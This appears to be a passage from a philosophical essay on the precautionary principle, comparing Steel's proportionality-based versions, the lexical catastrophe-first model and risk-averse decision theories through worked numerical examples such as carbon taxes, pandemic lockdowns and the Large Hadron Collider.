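Smith would also replace improbability with abnormality. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A long delay on a short bus journey would need one, but an opponent's lucky hand at poker would not. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, retell his example of a house that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing one kind of asbestos and the same chance of containing another. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, people may ignore each kind but not asbestos in general, which has a probability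 of 1 in 10,000 if the house can't contain both. Degrees of abnormality don't add up as these probabilities do. Finding one kind or the other is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so the answer doesn't depend on whether people consider the kinds separately or together.

Lundgren and Stefánsson object that abnormal outcomes can be probable or extremely harmful, and give dangerous levels of radon in building materials as an example. Smith replies that whether an outcome is abnormal depends on the evidence. If we know only that radon levels are low on average, a high level wouldn't need special explanation, but it would if a thorough test had found nothing. He accepts that people may sometimes ignore extreme harms. For example, a driver going to the nearer shop might hit a diplomat's car and indirectly cause a nuclear war. If the calculation included this possibility,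 it could outweigh the distance and the price of the groceries.

Smith's answer is convincing for one drive to the shops, but a regulator makes many decisions of the same kind. Suppose 10,000 buildings have passed a thorough radon test, and each still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. A dangerous level in any one of them would need a special explanation, which makes it abnormal in Smith's sense. A dangerous level somewhere among the 10,000 is just as abnormal, because abnormality doesn't decrease as the number of buildings grows. Smith's theory permits the regulator to use ordinary expected value, but it also permits her to ignore the danger altogether, even though about ten of the buildings are probably unsafe.

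## Steel's version: precautions that pass their own test

Stefánsson doubted that a ceiling on risk could vary from one decision to the next without becoming ad hoc. Steel also lets the standard vary, but he gives rules for how. He calls any statement that fixes a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy a "version" of the precautionary principle. One of his examples bans an activity if it might lead to irreversible harm. Another requires replacing the activity with a feasible alternative, if there is one, once some scientific evidence shows that it will cause such harm. Steel thinks the right version depends on the case.

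With so many versions, is there still one precautionary principle? Hartzell-Nichols prefers several separate principles, but Steel objects that if nothing connects them, calling them all precautionary is an empty label. His own versions must all satisfy two requirements. They must meet the requirement of proportionality, and they must satisfy his meta-principle, which excludes versions that let scientific uncertainty paralyze decisions.

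### Consistency and efficiency

Proportionality ordinarily means that a response should match the scale of the threat. Earlier defenders used the idea to point out that regulators have milder options than a ban. Steel thinks they were on the right track but hadn't answered the critics, because a mild remedy can have dangerous side effects too. He therefore defines proportionality by two requirements:

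- **Consistency:** the version that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that a version can consistently recommend, people should prefer the less costly.

Consistency requires judging the remedy by the same standard as the threat. Steel mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as something this requirement might exclude. A supporter of the invasion could call it a precaution against a possible attack with weapons of mass destruction. But wars also kill people and can spread, so if weak evidence of an attack is enough under some version of the principle, equally weak evidence of a disastrous war may have to be enough too. If no version can consistently recommend the invasion, its supporters need an argument other than the precautionary principle.

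The test can also lead to better remedies. A tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water may fail the test because it would close small suppliers and push their customers to contaminated wells, but it may pass if a subsidy keeps those suppliers open. A regulator whose remedy fails can therefore redesign it before changing the conditions that trigger the principle.

### A carbon tax and three standards of evidence

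The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steel's procedure for choosing a version of the precautionary principle. Decision-makers select a safety target and define the harm as a failure to meet it. They then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a version they can apply consistently. Steel's main example is climate change, with catastrophe as the harm and a carbon tax as a possible remedy. The table shows what happens under three standards of evidence.

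| Evidence required | Does it call for action on emissions? | Does it condemn the carbon tax? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is possible | Yes | Yes | Inconsistent |
| There is a scientifically plausible mechanism for catastrophe | Yes | No | The tax passes |
| Catastrophe is proven | Not until proof arrives | No | The meta-principle rejects the delay |

If a catastrophe only has to be possible, Manson's story about a depression and a dictatorship counts against the tax, so the principle needs a higher standard. Boyer-Kassem (2019) reports in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015* that Steel favours a version under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism.

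Climate change meets this standard. Scientists can explain how emissions could raise sea levels and ruin harvests, and Steel calls the possible effects catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. He finds little basis for claiming that a carbon tax would cause an economic catastrophe. The estimates he uses, which Manson repeats in his review of Steel's book, put the cost of an effective tax at 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, even the higher figure would delay reaching the same level of output by only about 14 months.

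Efficiency then narrows the choice of remedy. Suppose a government is also considering an immediate ban on fossil fuels and a detailed set of rules for each industry. The ban fails the consistency test because it would stop tractors, fertiliser plants and food deliveries, and so could plausibly cause a famine. If the tax and the rules would both meet the safety target, but the tax costs 2 per cent of output and the rules cost 3, the tax is the more efficient choice. A tax of one cent per tonne would cost even less, but it would not meet the target.

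Manson objects that Steel has chosen easy cases and has not defined "catastrophe". He asks what makes something an economic catastrophe and how to compare it with a health catastrophe. The answer matters because a remedy passes if its side effects fall just short of catastrophe and fails if they go just beyond it. Few people would call a loss of 3.5 per cent catastrophic, but many would use the word for the Great Depression, when American output fell by about a quarter. A climate policy that cost 12 per cent of world output would fall between the two, and we can't use Steel's version to assess it until someone defines the threshold. "Irreversible" raises the same difficulty. Manson infers that Steel uses it for damage from which recovery takes a long time, and asks how long recovery must take to count.

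### Models that nobody has tested

Steel defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose predictions have been well confirmed for the task in question, rather than as a lack of probabilities. Car insurers have such a model, since they can check their forecasts against millions of claims. An economist might have a model that gives a 2 per cent chance of social collapse after severe warming, but nobody can check it against earlier collapses of that kind, so Steel would still call this uncertainty.

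On this definition, uncertainty comes in degrees and depends on the question. A climate model may be well confirmed for predicting the planet's average temperature but not for predicting one country's harvest in 2100.

Steel's versions only require officials to judge whether the evidence meets the chosen standard, for example whether a mechanism is scientifically plausible. Officials do not need the precise probabilities that cost-benefit analysis, as Steel understands it, requires. Stefánsson counts Steel among the philosophers whose principle can and often does conflict with cost-benefit analysis and standard decision theory.

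Suppose a catastrophe has a value of −1,000, there is a plausible mechanism for it, and the only remedy costs 10 and could not itself cause a catastrophe. According to an untested model, the remedy would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, an expected gain of 1. Anyone willing to calculate with this figure will reject the remedy, but Steel's version recommends it. If experts can say only that the reduction is between 0.1 and 3 points, the expected gain is between 1 and 30, so expected-value reasoning can't settle whether to use the remedy. Steel's version again recommends it.

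Boyer-Kassem complains that Steel doesn't explain how his principle relates to ordinary risk aversion, or whether it extends naturally to cases with known probabilities. Suppose years of testing confirm the model and its figure of 0.1 points. If Steel's version still applies, the government keeps paying 10 for an expected gain that everyone now knows to be 1. If it no longer applies, the advice reverses even though the danger is exactly what the model indicated all along. Someone would then have to decide how much testing is enough to reverse the advice, because a definition that comes in degrees doesn't supply a cutoff.

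Steel may prefer to keep the precaution, since his meta-principle can apply even when people know the probabilities. Stefánsson notes that in later work, Steel and the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches also do not treat precaution mainly as a rule for decisions without numbers.

Steel also disagrees with cost-benefit analysis about how to treat future losses, which analysts usually discount. At 5 per cent a year, a loss of 1,000 a century from now counts as about 7.6 today, so an analyst would refuse to pay 10 now to prevent it, even if the catastrophe were certain. Steel wants policy to treat the generations impartially. He argues that a climate policy has to continue for a long time, so a rational planner must consider whether later generations will be willing to carry it on.

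Christian Munthe doubts that this argument leads to impartiality. In his review essay *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (2015), he points out that later generations may care less about their own descendants than the first planners did. They may also continue a policy even though their ancestors discounted their interests. And the argument doesn't cover people whom the policy harms after the plan has ended. Even if Munthe is wrong, people who calculate expected values can also count every generation equally. So Steel's refusal to discount doesn't lead to a verdict that they would reject if they held the same values.

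### When no remedy passes

Munthe considers Steel's book the best general philosophical treatment of precaution up to that time, but he thinks Steel misdescribes what consistency does. Steel says that consistency eliminates versions of the precautionary principle that ban everything. According to Munthe, consistency only prevents such a version from justifying any precaution, so the version could remain valid but useless, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. He would instead directly require that an acceptable version not systematically ban all the options.

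Steel's procedure for choosing a version partly meets this objection, because it tells officials to look for a standard of evidence under which the principle allows some remedy, though sometimes they may not find one. Suppose they grade evidence as strong, some, minimal or merely possible, and the threat and the remedy could each cause a catastrophe.

| Evidence against the activity | Evidence against the remedy | Least demanding standard that works |
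|---|---|---|
| Strong | Merely possible | Minimal |
| Strong | Some | Strong |
| Some | Some | None |

The remedy passes only when the evidence against the activity is stronger than the evidence against the remedy. This condition is sensible and explains why the carbon tax does well. It also resembles a judgement about which catastrophe is more likely. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, stronger evidence goes with a higher probability, and the remedies are cheap, someone reasoning by expected value will often favour the same remedies.

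In the last row the procedure gives no advice. Steel can say that this is right, because a principle that recommended the remedy on such evidence would also have to condemn it. But "some" evidence may cover a wide range of probabilities, so the activity might be clearly more likely than the remedy to cause a catastrophe even though both get the same grade. The catastrophes may also differ in size. If the activity could kill a million people and the remedy a thousand, both may count as catastrophic, and the remedy fails the test.

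Officials can avoid this second problem by raising the harm condition to, say, 100,000 deaths, so that only the activity meets it and the remedy passes. That seems the right result, but they reached it by noticing that one danger was much worse than the other and choosing a threshold between them. A critic could reasonably say that they weighed the risks first and wrote the principle afterwards.

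### Choosing the safety target

Munthe argues that there are countless ways to set the harm and knowledge conditions, and that proportionality allows many of them even though they lead to radically different policies. They differ greatly on how much people should give up for safety, which he calls the "price of precaution".

Steel's partial answer is that once officials have specified the harm, they must use the least demanding standard of evidence that works, so they can't pick whichever suits them. Boyer-Kassem also mentions a theorem in the book's appendix about the uniqueness of suitable versions. But officials still have to choose the harm. A target of 1.5 degrees of warming and a target of 3 degrees might both have remedies that pass the consistency test, and the first would cost far more to meet.

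Boyer-Kassem concludes that Steel has not provided a rule that people can apply without discussion and value judgements. The philosopher Colin Klein expects a similar limitation in law. Commenting on Jonathan Birch's proposal to extend the precautionary principle to animal sentience, Klein follows Steel in treating the principle as a norm about other norms. He suggests that laws based on it will probably be less fine-grained than people would hope.

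Expected-value reasoning needs value judgements too, since somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is. The charge of triviality depends more on how officials choose the target. If they start with 1.5 degrees, find it too expensive and settle on 2, they have already compared costs with benefits, and applying Steel's version merely implements the result. If they choose 1.5 degrees in advance and keep to it regardless of expense, unless doing so would cause another catastrophe, they may well depart from cost-benefit analysis. They then have to justify their choice of target to everyone else.

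Munthe thinks that only ethics can supply the reason, and that Steel avoids ethics. Steel's main argument for precaution is that harmful delay has historically been much more common than harmful haste, so policy needs a corrective. Munthe replies that nobody can call the delays errors without a view about which harms are worth preventing. This is true, but it does little damage to Steel's argument in a case like asbestos, which almost any ethical theory would count as a disaster. The history can support a stricter policy than the one that failed, but it can't show how much stricter, such as whether a government should give up 2 or 10 per cent of output for safety.

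Boyer-Kassem adds that the history covers only part of the scope Steel claims for his principle. It concerns environmental and health policy, catastrophic harms and plausible mechanisms. Steel lets both the harm and the standard of evidence vary, and he also discusses pre-emptive war and the personal decision to ride a motorcycle without a helmet.

### Does efficiency bring cost-benefit analysis back?

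Steel's efficiency requirement is open to the complaint that Turner and Hartzell made about cost-effective precautions, but he has a good answer. If two remedies meet the same target, officials can compare their costs without deciding how bad the catastrophe would be. A tax that costs 2 per cent of output is cheaper than regulations that cost 3 per cent, whatever value anyone puts on a stable climate.

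The comparison may be uncertain. If the tax would cost between 1 and 3.5 per cent and the rules between 2 and 3, nobody can tell which is cheaper. Steel says officials must not use such uncertainty to keep delaying, so at some point they should stop commissioning studies and adopt one of the two.

Because efficiency ignores the value of extra safety, though, the precautionary principle can, strangely, be less cautious than expected-value reasoning. Suppose one remedy just meets the target at a cost of 10, while another costs 10.1 and halves the remaining risk. Efficiency selects the first, but someone reasoning by expected value would buy the second if the remaining risk were large enough. Steel could tighten the target, but the obvious reason to do so is that the extra safety is worth more than 0.1.

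Steel accuses the analysts who study the trade-offs of regulation of looking only for bad side effects and ignoring good ones. (Manson answers that this is a fault in the people who have used the method so far, not in the method.) Yet the consistency test also counts only harms. If a carbon tax saves lives by reducing air pollution, those lives can't help it pass. Officials could subtract them from the cost of the tax when they apply the efficiency requirement, but they would then have to put a price on them, as cost-benefit analysts do.

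Steel's version still does not contradict itself, because it cannot justify a remedy that it condemns. Nor is it trivial once the target is fixed. In the earlier example it recommended paying 10 for an expected gain of 1, and it would recommend paying 100 or 300 if no cheaper remedy met the target and the expense was not itself catastrophic. Many people will find this excessive. Steel distinguishes what the principle recommends in a given context from whether people should act on it there, so they could accept his version and still decline to pay. But he needs a reason for following the recommendation at 10 and setting it aside at 300. If the reason is that 300 is too much to pay for so small a reduction in risk, the decision rests on the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, and the critics are right about that use of the principle.

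## The lexical version: catastrophe first, other benefits second

Steel's version leaves open how much a government should pay for a small reduction in risk. In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a model in which any price is acceptable unless paying it would itself risk a catastrophe. Their model gives lexical priority to avoiding catastrophe, which means ranking options by the chance of catastrophe and using ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. Dictionaries order words in a similar way, comparing the second letters only when the first letters match. Steel and Bartha extended the model in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023).

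### Two scales of value

As Stefánsson sets it out, the model gives each outcome two scores. The first, *u*₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, *u*₂, covers the ordinary costs and benefits. For each option, people then work out an expected value on each scale separately:

EU₁(A) = Σ *p*(*s* | A) × *u*₁(A, *s*)

EU₂(A) = Σ *p*(*s* | A) × *u*₂(A, *s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, and *p*(*s* | A) is its probability if people choose A. The sums run over all states. Because *u*₁ is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe. B ranks above A if B has the higher EU₁, or if they have the same EU₁ and B has the higher EU₂.

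The table applies this to the four options that Peterson's principle ranked in a cycle. An excellent result is still worth 100, and the catastrophe now counts only on the first scale.

| Option | EU₁ | EU₂ | Expected value with the catastrophe at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 20 | −30 |
| B | −0.06 | 32 | −28 |
| C | −0.07 | 44 | −26 |
| D | −0.08 | 56 | −24 |

The lexical order is A, B, C, D, the reverse of the order by expected value. No cycle arises because the rule rejects the first step, from A to B.

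The rule is also consistent. It can rank any two pairs of scores, so a finite list of options has at least one at the top, and the rule can't forbid them all. It gives advice in some cases where earlier versions gave none. For example, when every option exceeds a ceiling on risk, the lexical rule still selects the least risky one.

### The axiom the model gives up

Decision theorists derive expected-value reasoning from a few axioms about preferences. The lexical model gives up only one of these standard axioms, continuity. It still requires that people can rank all their options and that the ranking is transitive. It also keeps independence, under which mixing the same third prospect into two options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

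Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, explain continuity using someone who prefers outcome C to B and B to A. The axiom requires some probability at which this person would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with that probability and A otherwise. If C is an excellent result worth 100, B an ordinary result worth 0 and A a catastrophe worth −1,000, someone who calculates expected values is indifferent when the chance of C is 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. On the lexical model, the gamble is worse than B even when the chance of C is 99.9999 per cent and better than B at 100 per cent, so there is no point of indifference.

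Without continuity, the model also lacks the trade-off condition, so the theorems that Peterson and Stefánsson based on that condition don't count against it. This approach has precedents. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) traces the idea of putting safety first to Roy, who in 1952 judged investment portfolios by how likely they were to fall below a disaster level. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) replaces continuity with an axiom called "Safety First", which assumes a single critically unsafe outcome, and derives a similar pair of scores. The first is the probability of safety minus 1, and the second is the expected utility if nothing unsafe happens.

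Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows why we can't give catastrophe priority more simply by keeping one scale and making the catastrophe infinitely bad. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and any of three drugs would cure the disease, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and a minute fraction of 1 per cent. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so all three drugs come out equally bad and the doctor may pick any of them. With two scales, the doctor must pick the drug least likely to kill the patient.

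### Several catastrophes at once

Critics have objected that a precautionary principle can't explain how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes, or between catastrophes and lesser problems. Steel and Bartha respond by proving which divisions are best under different assumptions. As Stefánsson reports, the goal depends on the kind of catastrophe. If several equally bad catastrophes could all happen, people should minimise the expected number of them. If a catastrophe would be "terminal", meaning that nothing that happens after it makes any difference, people should minimise the probability that any such catastrophe occurs. Human extinction is the most plausible example of a terminal catastrophe.

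The two goals can conflict, as an invented example shows.

| Plan | Risks | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two independent risks of 10% | 0.200 | 19.0% |
| Second | One risk of 19.5% | 0.195 | 19.5% |

The second plan is better if the catastrophes are famines, because the first plan could cause two of them. But if either catastrophe would end humanity, the first plan is better, because a second catastrophe would do no further harm.

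The distinction also affects budgets. Suppose two independent threats have probabilities of 20 and 10 per cent, and a government can afford to reduce one of them by 5 percentage points. If the threats are famines, either choice lowers the expected number from 0.30 to 0.25. If they are threats of extinction, reducing the likelier one leaves a total risk of 23.5 per cent, and reducing the other leaves 24 per cent. In both cases, once the cheap precautions against one threat run out, money may do more good against the other, so the rule often favours dividing the budget.

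Steel and Bartha also explain how their model can recommend balancing disaster prevention against other concerns. The easiest case is a tie, where further spending would not lower the chance of catastrophe, so the second scale determines where the rest of the money goes. Such ties are hard to find in practice because a government can almost always pay for another telescope to look for asteroids or another laboratory to watch for new diseases.

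### Projects that never end

Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that every form of precaution has trouble with threats to humanity's existence. People always make decisions without some of the relevant facts, and have to choose between acting now and spending time and money to learn more. Institutions usually settle this with a convention. Drug regulators, for example, ask for certain kinds of evidence and then decide, though nobody can prove that they stopped at exactly the right point. When humanity's existence is threatened, no further study seems too expensive, so each threat acts like a black hole, drawing in all the time and money people could have spent on anything else.

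Munthe argues that Steel's efficiency requirement doesn't help, because it minimises the cost of reaching a given level of safety without limiting the level. He also doesn't think people can ignore threats just because the evidence for them is poor. The usual reason for taking existential risks seriously is that the harm is immense even if its likelihood is vague, and that reason applies to poorly supported threats too.

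In 2015 Munthe asked on his blog why people who argue this way don't also attend mass, as Pascal's wager would recommend. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that rival religions demand incompatible things, so the wager supports none of them, and that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for hell. He added that most advocates want only a moderate amount of research. Munthe answers that people can also imagine many incompatible ways of saving the world, that any cutoff for evidence is arbitrary, and that advocates still have to explain why they would stop at a moderate amount if the end of humanity outweighs everything else.

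Munthe worries that people might spend everything on the first existential risk they think of. Steel and Bartha's model solves this part of the problem, because minimising the total chance of extinction would require people to compare threats. But the model makes the rest of the problem worse. As long as another billion dollars would lower the chance of extinction at all, none of it could go to clean drinking water for its own sake. Farms, hospitals and schools would keep some of their funding because a society needs them to be able to prevent extinction, but anything that doesn't help humanity survive would get nothing.

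Munthe sketches two ways out. One is to identify an option that is "good enough", after which further precaution becomes much harder to justify. People facing a new crop with unknown ecological effects might spend a fair amount on research and then decide, knowing they could have learned more. He thinks "good enough" needs an absolute standard, because a compromise between the available options would itself be pulled towards the black hole. But he has not worked out what that standard is.

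He slightly prefers the other solution, fixing end points and exit points in advance. People are reluctant to begin a project that might consume everything, and once they begin, they keep finding reasons to continue. Limits help with both problems, and they can be somewhat arbitrary as long as they work reasonably well. A government could sensibly adopt either solution, but both conflict with strict lexical priority, because stopping at a limit means accepting an avoidable risk of extinction for the sake of ordinary goods.

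### When the precaution is a moral catastrophe

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne generalise the model to cases in which a precaution wrongs the people it targets. Health authorities have long barred men who have sex with men from giving blood, because HIV is more common in this group and tests can't detect an infection for about the first ten days. Critics call the ban discrimination because it depends on a donor's sexual orientation and not on whether he has recently taken risks. The generalised model adds an ethical score and lets people decide where it ranks.

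| Person | What comes first | Does this person admit the donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Avoiding infections, then avoiding discrimination | No |
| Bob | Avoiding discrimination, then avoiding infections | Yes |
| Carmen | Both together, on one scale | It depends on the numbers |
| Fuyumi | Nothing, since all consequences share one scale | It depends on the numbers |

If Carmen values an infection at −1 and the ban at −0.01, she admits the donors when the chance of an undetected infection is below 1 per cent. Fuyumi reasons by expected value, the special case of the model in which nothing has priority. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne acknowledge that a model with so many adjustable parts can fit almost any opinion. They reply that it helps people ask the right questions, namely whether the two wrongs are comparable and, if not, which matters more.

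Those are good questions, but Anna's and Bob's answers have far-reaching consequences. Bob must accept the donors even if half of them are infected. Anna must exclude every group with any chance of carrying HIV, including heterosexual donors. To avoid closing the blood service, she has to count deaths from a blood shortage as catastrophes too, and then she has to compare the numbers of deaths, as an ordinary analyst would.

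### One more patient

In his 2024 paper, Stefánsson raises a trilemma for the lexical model, which requires a line between catastrophes and other outcomes. If the line is sharp, a trivial difference between two outcomes has extreme consequences. If the line is vague, the model either permits people to choose in circles or leaves them with no permissible option.

His main example is a government deciding whether to lock down early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose it regards 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and the government is about to decide against one because the economic gain is worth it. Then another expert predicts 10,000. Everyone considers him the least trustworthy of the experts, but he might be right. If a lockdown would rule out that outcome, the lexical rule now requires one, however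 large the economic gain from staying open.

A defender might say that the 10,000th patient does matter that much, perhaps because there are only 9,999 beds. Stefánsson answers that even then only one patient goes without a bed. That may be tragic, but it can't explain why some economic gain would justify risking 9,999 patients while none would justify risking 10,000. In an example about triage, Steel and Bartha suggest that each patient's death might count as a catastrophe. This avoids the arbitrary line, and Stefánsson accepts that it may suit the staff of a small intensive care unit. But a government that adopted this view would have to lock down whenever that reduced the expected number of deaths, whatever the economic cost.

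The other option is to make the line vague, so that one additional patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. Stefánsson imagines a long series of policies, each of which allows one more patient than the last and brings a larger economic gain. Each policy is preferred to the one before it, since the extra patient makes no decisive difference and the extra gain can be as large as necessary. Eventually the number of patients is clearly catastrophic, so the first policy is preferred to the last, and the government's preferences form a cycle. If all the policies are available at once, each is worse than some other. The defender can't avoid this by letting economic gains outweigh any number of patients, because the model would then be ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

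Perhaps, somewhere in the series, there is no fact about whether the next policy is better than the one before it. If the government may then choose either policy, it could still go round the circle. If it may choose neither, it faces the same paralysis that Sunstein found in the strong version.

Stefánsson concedes that his examples rely on unrealistically exact forecasts. In a real pandemic, the government might face a 2 per cent chance of reaching 10,000 patients with a lockdown and a 2.1 per cent chance without one. The late expert would then only raise the second figure slightly, which would not change the rule's advice. But the lexical rule would already have required the lockdown before he arrived, whatever its other effects short of catastrophe, because it slightly lowered the chance of catastrophe. More realistic forecasts therefore remove the sudden change in the rule's advice only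 because that advice is already extreme.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Some catastrophes seem not to come in degrees. Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument that human extinction differs in kind from a disaster that a few people survive. That would justify a sharp line between catastrophes and other outcomes, but the same trouble arises with probabilities.

In 2008 CERN, the European physics laboratory, prepared to switch on the Large Hadron Collider. The German biochemist Otto Rössler and others warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Opponents went as far as the European Court of Human Rights to stop it, but the courts dismissed their claims. CERN's safety review concluded that there was no danger, because natural collisions of the same kind had occurred many times in the Earth's lifetime. Stefánsson thinks that CERN was justified in going ahead, but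 not in being absolutely certain that it was safe. Rössler's argument, though almost certainly mistaken, should have raised the probability of disaster very slightly. Under the lexical rule, that increase was enough to require CERN to abandon the experiment, however valuable it might be.

Every option carries some risk of extinction, including leaving the collider switched off, but a minute difference in risk would still determine the choice, because the rule selects whichever option carries less. The rule could even favour running the collider, if better physics had a slightly larger chance of saving humanity one day than the experiment had of destroying it. The decision would depend on which of two nearly baseless guesses was larger, and the value of the physics itself would not affect it.

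CERN could instead ignore risks below some cutoff. But if a second dissenting professor raises the probability of catastrophe from just below the cutoff to just above it, the experiment again becomes unacceptable, however large its benefits. If the cutoff is vague, a long enough line of professors, each adding a negligible amount to the probability, recreates the circle.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the trilemma, but Smith's 2025 paper develops a lexical theory with a cutoff. He wants to explain how someone could hold that no number of headaches is as bad as a death, yet drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers. The plain lexical rule forbids the drive because a fatal accident is possible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) mentions a similar result for AI systems with lexical goals, where a rule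 against killing may stop the system from driving to get coffee. Smith avoids this by discarding outcomes with negligible probability, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then applying the lexical ranking.

A cutoff based on probability would bring back the problem with the two kinds of asbestos, because people could divide a danger into parts that are each improbable enough to ignore. He therefore defines negligible outcomes by their abnormality, as in his earlier theory.

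This would probably let CERN proceed, since a disaster at the collider would need a great deal of explaining after billions of years of harmless natural collisions. But it doesn't answer the trilemma. Smith measures abnormality in whole-number degrees and sets a threshold among them, and Stefánsson had already objected that a threshold this precise gives one small step unlimited importance. The new theory also doesn't resolve the lockdown example, because the difficulty there is how bad an outcome has to be, not how remote.

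### Extreme verdicts or a useful approximation

Taken literally, the lexical version is consistent and far from trivial, but hard to believe. Bartha and DesRoches accept that it can have counterintuitive absolutist implications but think they can justify them. They defend the model mainly by arguing that it describes how people reason about precaution in actual cases. Stefánsson allows that they may be right about this. If they are, his trilemma is a problem for precaution itself.

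They also offer a practical defence that doesn't require anyone to believe catastrophes outweigh everything else. Sometimes the probabilities and values are too unclear for standard decision theory to give an answer, and sometimes people's preferences are discontinuous only within the range of benefits and risks they realistically face. Steel and Bartha similarly call the model a "sufficiently good approximation", which in practice may work better than a model that needs exact probabilities. Stefánsson agrees that it may often do better than a futile attempt to calculate expected values.

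The point about a realistic range brings the charge of triviality back. For options A to D, valuing the catastrophe at −1,300 instead of −1,000 makes expected-value reasoning give the lexical order, because each extra percentage point of risk then lowers expected value by 13 and adds a benefit of only 12. In any single choice among a finite number of options, some finite value for the catastrophe is low enough to have the same effect. No finite value works for every possible choice, since a big enough benefit would outweigh it. But if defenders trust the rule only where benefits are never that big, they are using it as a shortcut to what expected-value reasoning would recommend if the catastrophe had a very low value, and critics have no reason to object to that.

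The case of unclear probabilities is more promising for the lexical rule. Suppose an official knows that a project adds somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 to the chance of catastrophe, and can't tell whether the catastrophe would be a thousand or a hundred thousand times as bad as the project is good. She can't reach an answer by expected-value reasoning. Under the lexical rule she should refuse, and she needs to know only that the project adds some risk. But she still needs a reason to favour caution, since a rule that put benefits first, as in Stewart's reversed ordering, might lead her to approve the project. Steel's history of late warnings is some reason to lean towards caution, but not regardless of how much benefit is lost.

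The rule also works only if the official can tell which option is more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a precaution has a 1 to 3 per cent chance of causing one and doing nothing has a 2 to 4 per cent chance, she can't be sure which is safer. She also can't treat the two as tied and decide by ordinary benefits, because the model allows that only when the probabilities are equal.

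## Risk-averse versions: giving bad outcomes extra weight

The lexical rule leads to extreme verdicts because no benefit can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. A more moderate defender could let benefits count but give bad outcomes more weight than expected-value reasoning does. Critics can answer that the extra weight is unnecessary because expected-value reasoning already justifies caution when harm is irreversible and people will soon know more.

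### Waiting to learn

Suppose a company wants to release an engineered microbe that helps crops grow. The microbe is probably harmless, in which case it brings benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it ruins the soil, for a net loss of 50 a year. The table shows the expected value of each choice over two years. In one column, scientists finish tests after the first year and learn for certain whether the microbe is harmful.

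| Choice | With tests | Without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to recall the microbe | 8 | 8 |
| Release now, with a way to recall it | 13 | 8 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 9 | 4 |

Releasing the microbe irrevocably is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8, which is better than never releasing it. If tests are coming, waiting is better still. The company loses the first year's benefits but releases the microbe only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. Waiting is no longer better if nobody will do the tests, or if the company can recall the microbe after seeing the results.

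Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, trace the idea to 1974 work by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and by Claude Henry. In these models, people who expect to learn more should invest less now in activities that harm the environment. In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich identified a related "precautionary effect" and used it to interpret the precautionary principle within ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But people who expect better information can also expect to make better decisions later, so they may take more risk now.

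The charge of triviality is most persuasive here. The Rio text mentions irreversible damage and cost-effective measures, and an economist would have reasons to care about both without a precautionary principle. Option value also explains why stockpiling swine flu vaccine could be sensible. The economist Alan Randall even builds learning into his precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that the more people are likely to learn from a remedy, the less evidence they need before using it.

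Henry and Henry object that the documents are about uncertainty itself, not about the prospect of resolving it. If no tests are coming, expected-value reasoning favours releasing the microbe immediately, even though nobody knows whether it is safe. Anyone who wants to hold it back in that case needs a different rule. Option value can also count against a precaution. A government that can't recover the cost of a sea wall may do better to wait until it knows how far the sea will rise.

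### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Each new species is worth the same to her, so expected-value reasoning can't explain her caution by adjusting the values, as it can for the person who pays $20 because a large loss would mean missing the rent.

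Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that people like Sheila are rational. In her theory, choices depend on a person's attitude to risk as well as on values and probabilities. To calculate the risk-weighted expected utility of an option, list its outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Then:

REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × [*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

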